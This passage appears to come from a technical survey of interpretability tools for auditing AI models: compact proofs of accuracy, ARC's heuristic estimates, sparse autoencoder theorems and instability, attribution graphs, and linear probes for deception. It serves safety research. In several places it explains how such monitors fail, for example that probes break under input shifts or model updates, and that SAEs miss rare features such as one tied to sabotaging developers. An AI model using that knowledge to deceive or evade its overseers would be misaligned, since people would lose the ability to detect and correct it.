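| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | 0.000003 | 2<sup>21</sup> |

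The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Going from cubic to sub-cubic reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The proof in the last row guarantees a correct answer on about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The cruder bound in that row uses only the singular values of the leftover matrix, which measure its overall size. The better bound also uses the fact that only differences between logits can change the answer.

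Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the model. They measured understanding by counting the numbers that still had to be filled in by observation. The count falls from about 2<sup>30</sup> for brute force (64 logits for each of 2<sup>24</sup> sequences) to 2<sup>14</sup> for the cubic proof. They also found that proofs using a simplified table of attention scores gave higher bounds for models whose real table was closer to the simplified one. This is decent evidence that the bound reflects the quality of the explanation, though they concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the model.

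Testing is better for someone who only wants to know the accuracy. With 5,000 random sequences, an auditor could typically conclude with 95% confidence that the accuracy is at least about 98%, a higher bound than any proof in the table gives except brute force. The proofs' advantage is that they don't depend on chance.

### Why worst-case errors compound

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate this product with little error, but when they approximated each matrix separately, the proof had to allow for the worst combination of the four errors. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

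For example, if 100 components each introduce an error of up to 0.01, the worst possible total is 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically about 0.1. Errors that multiply are worse. If fifty factors are each up to 10% too high, their product could be as much as 117 times its correct value, whereas independent errors in both directions would typically change it by a factor of about two.

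A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors do not line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors without recognisable structure stay small from layer to layer. Multiplying everything out would show whether they do in a particular model, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid that work.

### From toy tasks to language models

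*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) handles many neurons at once in a model that does modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial). An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. If the neurons can be arranged along a line so that neighbours respond almost alike, the sum is close to an integral with a known formula. For example, if 100 equally weighted neurons are evenly spaced along a line of length 1, and the response changes by at most 2 per unit of length, their average response is within 0.02 of the integral for every input. This is the same argument as testing a grid of inputs, but the grid runs over neurons and has only one dimension.

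Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set, such as two rotations. The contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe are of a network trained on such a task. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), later work found that a more detailed explanation of group operations gives a tighter bound for the same proof length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations because the proofs take into account several qualities of a good explanation.

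All these proofs needed a person to write them for one model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. Let ε<sub>ℓ</sub> bound the difference between the model's activations and the reconstruction at layer ℓ. If the layer can magnify differences by at most K<sub>ℓ</sub>, and the features themselves mispredict its output by at most t<sub>ℓ</sub>, then

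ε<sub>ℓ</sub> ≤ K<sub>ℓ</sub>ε<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + t<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here, too, errors compound. With K<sub>ℓ</sub> = 2 and t<sub>ℓ</sub> = 0.01 in each of 12 layers, the final bound is about 41.

Part of t<sub>ℓ</sub> comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof tracks the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the others as error. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and the trade-off between share and quality looked similar in Pythia models of very different sizes.

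The method can measure how features interact in real, though small, language models. It gives useful bounds within a single MLP layer, but its bound for a whole model is vacuous, so it does not yet give a useful guarantee of overall performance.

### Explanations that are not proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) helped fund the work on compact proofs, but argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that proof is too strict a standard for large networks and unworkable as a long-term goal. It points out that even for the small model that finds the largest number, the best available bound gets looser as the proofs get shorter. A proof has to cover every way parts of a network might interact, including those irrelevant to the behaviour, and proving that no hidden pattern exists is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal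 digits of π are zeros, although it is widely believed.

Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation assumes that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and it produces a best guess from the known structure. For example, the guess for how often each digit appears in π is one tenth of the time. The guess is defeasible, meaning it changes if someone finds more structure. ARC built such an explanation for the model that finds the largest number, estimating the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

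The evidence from that model only partly supports ARC's pessimism about proof. The shortest proofs give loose bounds, but better handling of the same errors raised one bound from almost zero to 63% with about the same amount of computation. Some of the looseness therefore came from the proof methods, and we can't tell from a one-layer model how much would remain in a large one.

ARC proposes surprise accounting as a way to grade explanations that aren't proofs. It adds two quantities, both measured in bits. The first is how much had to be assumed or found by checking to build the explanation, and the second is how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

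| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves are also related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also swapped between halves | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 results now carries log<sub>2</sub>(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise instead of 1. The full pattern shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of the two always outputs TRUE. That explanation is a proof and the intermediate ones are not, but the method can score them all on the same scale.

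### Estimating behaviour without sampling

Since 2025, ARC has focused on a more practical test of whether an estimate based on a model's structure can match random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation of the model. The estimate must be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that the estimate cannot assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a model outputs 1 on 100 random inputs, sampling suggests that it usually outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate needs a reason drawn from the model's structure to reach that conclusion.

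The best result so far concerns MLPs with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output without running it on any input. If the input to a single ReLU neuron follows a standard normal distribution, for example, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. In later layers the distributions are no longer exactly normal, so the algorithm tracks averages, covariances and a limited number of higher-order corrections from layer to layer.

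For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε² if the activation functions are polynomials and ε is at most of order 1/n. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, their best versions needed roughly 10 to 100 times fewer operations than sampling. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

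The method does particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same computation would almost always have given an estimate of zero. Estimating rare events is the method's most important use for safety, because a catastrophic output may never appear in a sample.

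The theorem bounds the squared error averaged over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. If the average squared error is ε², as many as 1% of networks could have errors of 10ε or more. Trained networks are also not random draws, because training selects their weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that higher-order patterns the algorithm ignores can become much more important after training, so the algorithm would need extra information about which ones to track.

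ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how difficult it is to explain even tiny trained networks. Its networks learn simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC explained a 10-parameter network almost completely, predicting its error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from a handful of calculations. For a 32-parameter network, ARC's estimate of accuracy was roughly as good as one from sampling. For a 432-parameter network, researchers worked out what several of the 16 neurons compute but could not use this to estimate accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC says that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

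### What a typical-case estimate gives up

An example from ARC shows both the gain and the risk of assuming independence. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>, and an auditor needs only about three million samples to estimate the separate probabilities. Without assuming independence, the auditor can conclude only that the chance is at most 10<sup>−6</sup>, because the three conditions might always occur together. The estimate is a trillion times lower than this bound solely because it assumes independence.

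In a model with a hidden trigger, events that look unrelated could all depend on that trigger. ARC responds that any such connection has a structural cause, which a good enough search would find and add to the explanation. But ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that an estimate can be terrible when its assumptions fail, and that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it. It also says that analysing a model's finished weights might be hopeless if someone deliberately obfuscated them. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms.

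*Competing with sampling* does not require the estimator to check that the explanation is accurate. This may be acceptable for a developer who runs the explaining algorithm alongside training, but an outside auditor who receives only the final weights and an explanation would have to trust the developer or repeat the work. With a compact proof, the auditor can check the theorem, run the program on the weights and get a valid bound without trusting whoever wrote the explanation.

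A proved lower bound on accuracy also can't overstate it. If a proof gives 95.3%, the true accuracy is at least that high, while an estimate of 99.9% could be too high by an unknown amount. Overestimating safety is the dangerous mistake when a safety case makes an absence claim, so there is a strong reason to keep using proofs wherever they give useful bounds, such as for small models or single layers.

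Neither approach works yet for large models. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might relax the worst-case requirement. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says that nobody can predict, by analysing how GPT-5.6 works, how often it will solve simple randomly generated maths problems. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI is broadly superhuman.

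## Sparse autoencoders: recovery theorems and empirical tests

Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the features they use to explain a large language model. Several theorems give conditions under which an SAE finds the true features behind a set of activations. Nobody has shown that a real language model meets those conditions, and most types of SAE have performed poorly in tests on data with known features.

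### The model and its loss

Let h be an activation vector. The encoder turns h into a code z, a long list of non-negative numbers that are mostly zero, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the dictionary directions, and there are usually many more of them than h has entries. An SAE feature is one of these directions together with its entry in the code. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise the average, over many activations, of

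|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ z<sub>i</sub>

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises codes with many or large entries. The penalty also makes the entries too small. If an activation is exactly a times a direction of length 1, and z is the code's entry for that direction, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2 instead of z = a. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of each code.

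Researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation.

### Three possible targets

Training directly optimises only reconstruction. Reconstruction error can be measured exactly on given inputs, and a test on new random inputs can add a statistical guarantee. But people who use SAEs often want more, such as the same dictionary and codes from every training run, or a dictionary that contains the features the model itself uses.

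If SAE training always recovered the model's own features, it would return the same dictionary on every run. But consistent results don't prove recovery, because training could return the same wrong directions each time. "The features the model uses" has no agreed definition, so most of the theorems use a more precise target. They assume that each activation is a sum h = Vx, where the columns of V are fixed true directions and x lists their strengths, most of them zero. Recovery then means that training finds V and x.

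### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) studies an SAE that has no biases or penalty and uses the same matrix to encode and decode. It proves that the true directions minimise the SAE's reconstruction error if the directions that share dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons, though the codes can be wrong even then.

In one of their examples, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second feature, which is actually the strongest, now looks weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

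This problem disappears under extreme sparsity, when nearly every activation contains at most one feature. Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions are then optimal and recover the right strengths, provided that no two directions point even partly the same way. If the dictionary also has exactly one direction per feature, the solution is unique apart from the order of the directions. But SAEs for language models typically use dozens or hundreds of features per activation, so the theorem doesn't apply if those counts are even roughly right.

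### A training method with a recovery proof

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove recovery when several features are active at once. Their conditions on the data are:

- Each activation combines at most a small, fixed number of features, with non-negative strengths.
- Features are not too weak when they are present.
- The true directions are nearly perpendicular to each other.
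- Any two of the n features rarely occur together. Of the inputs that contain one, the share that also contain the other must be far below 1/√n.

Under these conditions the data have essentially one smallest set of features. Any other decomposition that meets the same conditions only reorders the features, rescales them or splits them into parts, up to a small error.

A second theorem shows that a training method can find these features. It also assumes that the true directions are random, that all features are about equally common, and that the SAE has enough neurons. With high probability, every true feature then has a neuron pointing in almost exactly its direction after a fixed number of training steps.

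The theorem's conditions on co-occurrence and width are strict. With 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1%, so a feature for "Paris" could not appear alongside one for "France" even 1% of the time. The limit also appeared in simulations with 256 features, where recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n. If each activation contains three equally strong features, the theorem also requires the number of neurons to grow at least roughly as n<sup>2.5</sup>, although far fewer were enough in simulations.

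The proof covers a simplified method that fixes every neuron's bias and makes the SAE's output so small that the neurons don't affect each other's training. The practical version, which adjusts the biases during training so that groups of neurons fire at different target rates, has no such proof. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and learned more consistent features across runs, but an SAE with the ordinary penalty was even more consistent in three of four comparisons.

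### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) avoid assumptions about true features by asking only whether training runs agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the directions.

Two SAEs can share a dictionary and still activate different features on the same input. Suppose both have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 and may use two at a time. One can write the activation (2, 1) as 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, while the other writes it as 1 times the first plus √2 times the third. Both are exact, but an auditor would read different features from them. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder that uses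 every direction, there is another, equally accurate one that activates different features on some inputs.

To rule this out, they adapt a condition from signal processing called the restricted isometry property. It requires the dictionary to roughly preserve lengths:

(1 − δ)|v|² ≤ |Dv|² ≤ (1 + δ)|v|²

The original property covers every small set of directions, so checking it is infeasible. The approximate version covers only vectors v built from features that are active on one or both of two randomly drawn inputs. The example above fails it because the vector v = (1, 1, −√2) has squared length 4 but Dv = 0. This means δ would have to be at least 1, and the lower limit would rule nothing out.

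The main theorem shows that if two SAEs meet this condition, have sufficiently varied codes, and reconstruct almost every activation with a squared error of at most ε, their dictionaries and codes match up to an error that shrinks to zero as ε does. The theorem doesn't give a size for the mismatch at a given ε.

This theorem's central condition concerns the trained SAE, so researchers can measure it. Nelson and colleagues average the squared distance from 1 of the factors by which the dictionary stretches or shrinks squared lengths. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M with k = 40, the average is 0.183, which means a typical distance of about 0.43. But δ depends on the largest distance, which can be more than twice the typical one. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the typical distance would be about 0.32 and the largest about 0.75. The measurement also uses the 80 strongest features on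 one input in place of the features active on a pair of inputs.

They then changed the SAE to bring it closer to the theorem's conditions. In the table, the overlap of active features is the number of features that two runs both activate on an input, divided by the number that at least one of them activates.

| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
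|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| TopK with negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| The same, with a penalty that enforces the condition | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of their 40 active features. On synthetic data with random true directions, the last version was almost perfectly stable, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable codes. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero, but it suggests that today's SAEs are too inaccurate for the theorem to describe them. Nelson and colleagues blame the difficulty of optimising the more powerful encoder.

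### A test of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that true features exist and derive what we should then observe. They suppose that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most K of M fixed directions, that these directions meet a condition similar to the lower limit above, and that the coefficients vary enough. They prove that no other dictionary of size M can then describe every activation with at most K features per activation. They also prove that no dictionary of any size can do so with fewer than K, and that a dictionary smaller than M needs at least 2K.

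Real SAEs probably have too few directions to hold every feature. For a dictionary with m directions whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, a second theorem guarantees that it recovers feature i if

p<sub>i</sub> ≥ C T(m)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is how often the feature occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features less common than the m-th, and C is an unspecified constant. The theorem also requires that no feature nearly always accompanies another, though a further result allows some parent–child hierarchies.

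This predicts that many features in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on two models that turn each text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-direction SAEs had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all the larger ones. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas at most 15% of directions from principal component analysis matched.

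This is encouraging, and it contradicts the common view that larger SAEs only split features into finer ones. However, the theorem doesn't explain why so many features persisted. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers roughly the first √(m/C) features. With C = 1, it covers 64 of the 4,096 features, but about 2,900 persisted. The bound may be loose, as Peng and colleagues suspect, but persistent directions could also reflect common patterns in the text that the model doesn't use as units. The result also may not hold for activations inside a chatbot.

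### Which assumptions can be checked

| Assumption | Theorem | Can researchers check it on a trained SAE? |
|---|---|---|
| Low reconstruction error | Nelson and colleagues | Yes for a sample, but the theorem needs it for almost every activation |
| Approximate restricted isometry | Nelson and colleagues | Partly, since the measurement gives an average instead of the worst case |
| Sufficiently varied codes | Nelson and colleagues | Barely, because the same 40 features will seldom be active together twice |
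| Loss close to the best possible | Peng and colleagues | No, because nobody knows the best possible loss |
| True features rarely occur together | Chen and colleagues | Only for the SAE's own features, which may be the wrong ones |
| At most one true feature active at a time | Cui and colleagues | Not directly, but the SAE's own counts suggest that it is false |
| Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions | All except Nelson and colleagues | Only indirectly, by testing predictions |

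All these guarantees are therefore conditional for a real language model.

### Tests with known features and random baselines

With synthetic data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

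When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another architecture, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the other methods also had enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions.

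The true features of a real model are unknown, so one study compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on Gemma-2-2B. The partly random SAE that performed closest to the trained ones started with random dictionary directions, and training could not move any direction below a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value.

| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
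| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The random directions were only partly fixed. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value still has a component of length 0.6 that training can set freely, and the encoder is fully trained. With completely fixed random directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. So the tests detect some of what training achieves, but a score near 0.9 for labels or 0.7 for editing doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's features.

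### Automatic labels and unreliable benchmarks

An SAE can have 100,000 features or more, so researchers use language models to label them. Korznikov and colleagues followed a procedure in which one model reads up to 15 text passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A second model sees only the description and predicts which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Half of the new passages activate it, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

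A score of 90% can be misleading because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of passages and the label predicts correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the feature is active. Only about 8% of the passages that fit the label would then activate the feature. The score also measures only how well the label predicts when the feature is active, not what the model does with the feature. A label is therefore a heuristic, although its accuracy on random passages can have a statistical guarantee.

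*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six measures in SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite. Two measures remove selected SAE features and check whether this affects only the intended concept. When 500 features were removed, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, and Chanin recommends against using either. The most reliable measure tests how well a few SAE features predict a concept, averaged over 113 datasets. Scores for feature labels varied little when repeated on the same SAE, but the audit could not check them against true features because its synthetic data contain no text.

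Chanin also trained four similar variants of one SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three repeats. Researchers who compare similar designs using a single run may therefore be choosing by chance.

### How much changes between runs

The best-known result on instability is from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random starting weights, shared just 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than SAEs with the ordinary penalty, even though TopK did best at recovering synthetic features.

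In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared in either almost every run or almost none. Removing the unstable features hurt reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic labels described word fragments more often for unstable features and phrases more often for stable ones.

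With this many runs, a researcher can give a statistical guarantee for a single feature. If a feature chosen in advance reappears in all 95 other runs, then with 95% confidence it would reappear in at least 96.9% of further runs with the same data and settings. The guarantee covers only the feature's direction, so the code can still vary.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together span similar regions of activation space in every run. They conclude that different runs represent the same region using different directions. That is plausible, but the effective dimension of these regions is about 60% of the dimension of the whole space, so some of the overlap is unavoidable.

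Few auditors could train 96 SAEs, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) predicted stability from six statistics of a single run on Pythia-70m. Its classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. Surprisingly, features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable than isolated ones. The share of stable features was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256 most features were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

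### Transcoders and neurons

Transcoders predict an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can use them to follow how features in one layer affect those in the next.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons of the MLP that the transcoder approximates. These "neuron features" account for about half of all feature activations in the later layers of several models. They also account for most of the agreement between the transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's, which measures whether the two respond alike to small changes.

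Shabalin and Piotrowski's figures show that a small share of non-neuron features recur between training runs, so their claim that only neuron features recur is slightly too strong. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, roughly 2,200 of the 24,000 non-neuron features had a close match in another run, compared with 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features. With a million features, slightly more than half of the recurring features were non-neuron features, but these were only about 1% of all non-neuron features.

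They also replaced the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B with their own most active neurons, followed by a trained linear correction. This reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a higher reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide even to how well a substitute preserves behaviour. Transcoders were much better at representing very specific patterns, such as particular two-word phrases, so features that don't match neurons may still be useful.

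### Attribution graphs and their error terms

An attribution graph describes how a model reached one prediction, using transcoder features as the steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the current version at Anthropic. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

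ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>k≤ℓ</sub> D<sub>k→ℓ</sub> z<sub>k</sub>

Substituting these predictions for the MLPs' outputs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder had the same top next-token prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

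To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run, then add an error term y<sub>ℓ</sub> − ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> to each MLP prediction. The result matches the original output exactly, because

ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> + (y<sub>ℓ</sub> − ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub>) = y<sub>ℓ</sub>

This match holds whatever the transcoder predicts, even if its features are random. Suppose an MLP computes x² and the transcoder has learned 2x. At x = 3 the error term is 9 − 6 = 3, so the local model gives the correct 9. At x = 4, with the same error term, the local model gives 8 + 3 = 11, but the MLP gives 16. Ameisen and colleagues say that an exact match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

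The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge's value is the earlier feature's activation times its weight on the later one. With attention and rescaling frozen, a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its input, apart from any constant terms. Like Integrated Gradients, this method divides credit exactly, but it does so within the replacement model. The graph also doesn't show why an attention head attended to the positions it did.

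Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on features rather than error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input to the output that passes through features. The completeness score is the share of incoming edges, weighted by their influence on the output, that come from features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training these transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. High scores mean that error terms contribute little to the graph, but they don't show that the model itself uses these features. Korznikov and colleagues have not yet tried their random baselines on transcoders.

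### Unexpected hypotheses and how to confirm them

The best defence of SAEs is that they can be useful even if their decomposition is incorrect. An SAE can find a feature that nobody thought to look for, which researchers can then test on the original model. A probe can only look for a property that someone has already named, though SAEs have generally not beaten ordinary probes on such properties. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an SAE's features as a pragmatically useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

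In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Their graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter. To validate such graphs, they push the original model's activations along a feature's direction and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across prompts, the results mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs.

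The effect of each such intervention is measured exactly on the original model, even if the dictionary that suggested it is poor. The defence is therefore convincing for presence claims about what a given direction can do. It is less convincing as evidence that the model normally relies on that direction, because patching can activate a dormant pathway and partly random SAEs edit facts as well as trained ones. Researchers can guard against some of this by repeating the intervention on randomly chosen features unrelated to the concept, with the same number in each layer, as in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025).

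The defence also applies without a learned dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from the neurons of Gemma 3 27B, without training a transcoder, and found interpretable features related to distress.

The defence fails for claims that a feature is absent, because an intervention can only test a feature that the SAE has found. If an auditor searches a dictionary for signs of sabotage and finds none, the model may have no such feature, or the SAE may have missed it. In the synthetic test with realistic frequencies, even TopK missed 57% of the true features, mostly rare ones, and Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees recovery only of common ones. A feature that activates only when a model sees a chance to sabotage its developers' work would probably activate very rarely on the text used to train the SAE.

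## Probes and other trained readers of activations

An auditor with labelled examples of deception can train a probe to recognise it directly, whether or not a dictionary contains a matching feature. Ordinary testing can then bound the probe's error, but only for inputs like those in the test.

### How a linear probe is trained

A linear probe gives an activation vector h the score

s = w·h + b

Logistic regression, the usual method, converts this score into a probability that the property is present, 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible and leaves the model's own weights fixed.

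Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, train deception probes as follows:

1. Collect about 200 simple statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Feed each statement to the model twice as if it were the model's own answer, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive.
3. Record the activations at one layer over the answer, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true.
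4. Train the probe to predict which instruction the model received.

A probe's accuracy on its training data shows very little about how well it works. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, and with that many dimensions a linear classifier can usually fit 400 examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore measure the probe's error on held-out examples, which estimates how often it would be wrong on new examples from the same source.

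### What a clean test guarantees

Suppose a probe misses none of 300 independent deceptive responses. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>, which is about 5% when p is 0.01. The miss rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single miss would raise this upper limit to about 1.6%. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 deceptive responses without a miss.

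This is a statistical guarantee for the distribution that supplied the responses, and it holds only if nobody used them to train the probe or choose its settings. The responses must also be independent. If the 300 responses come from 10 scenarios, and the 30 responses to each scenario are nearly identical, the auditor effectively has 10 examples and the limit rises to 26%.

A probe that flags everything also misses nothing, so a limit on misses is useful only alongside a limit on false alarms.

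### Choosing a threshold

Using a probe as an alarm requires a threshold, the score above which it flags a response. One method is to score 999 honest responses and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new honest response from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the resulting 1,000, so its chance of landing in the top ten and setting off a false alarm is 1%. This figure is an average over possible sets of 999 responses.

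If the inputs change, the calculation no longer applies. Suppose honest and deceptive scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the threshold gives 1% false alarms. If a new kind of request raises honest scores by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate becomes 9%. If the new requests lower all scores by the same amount, a probe that caught 95% of deceptive responses catches 74%.

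The AUROC, or AUC, is the most common summary of a probe's performance, but it does not show whether the probe's threshold is still right. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If every score shifts by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same even though the threshold is now wrong.

Updating the model can also make a probe useless. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, since an affine map from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes' performance. Auditors should therefore treat a probe's test results as valid only for the version of the model tested.

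### Decodable, used and detectable in deployment

People often treat three claims about a probe as one:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable from the activations | Accuracy on held-out examples, compared with a control |
| The model uses the property | A change in behaviour when researchers remove or alter it |
| The probe will detect the property in deployment | Correctly labelled examples from deployment, or a good reason to think the test examples resemble them |

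A probe needs a control because it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the activations. For example, a flexible probe trained to identify parts of speech could memorise that "table" is usually a noun. In a control task, researchers give every word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels are unrelated to anything the model learned, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

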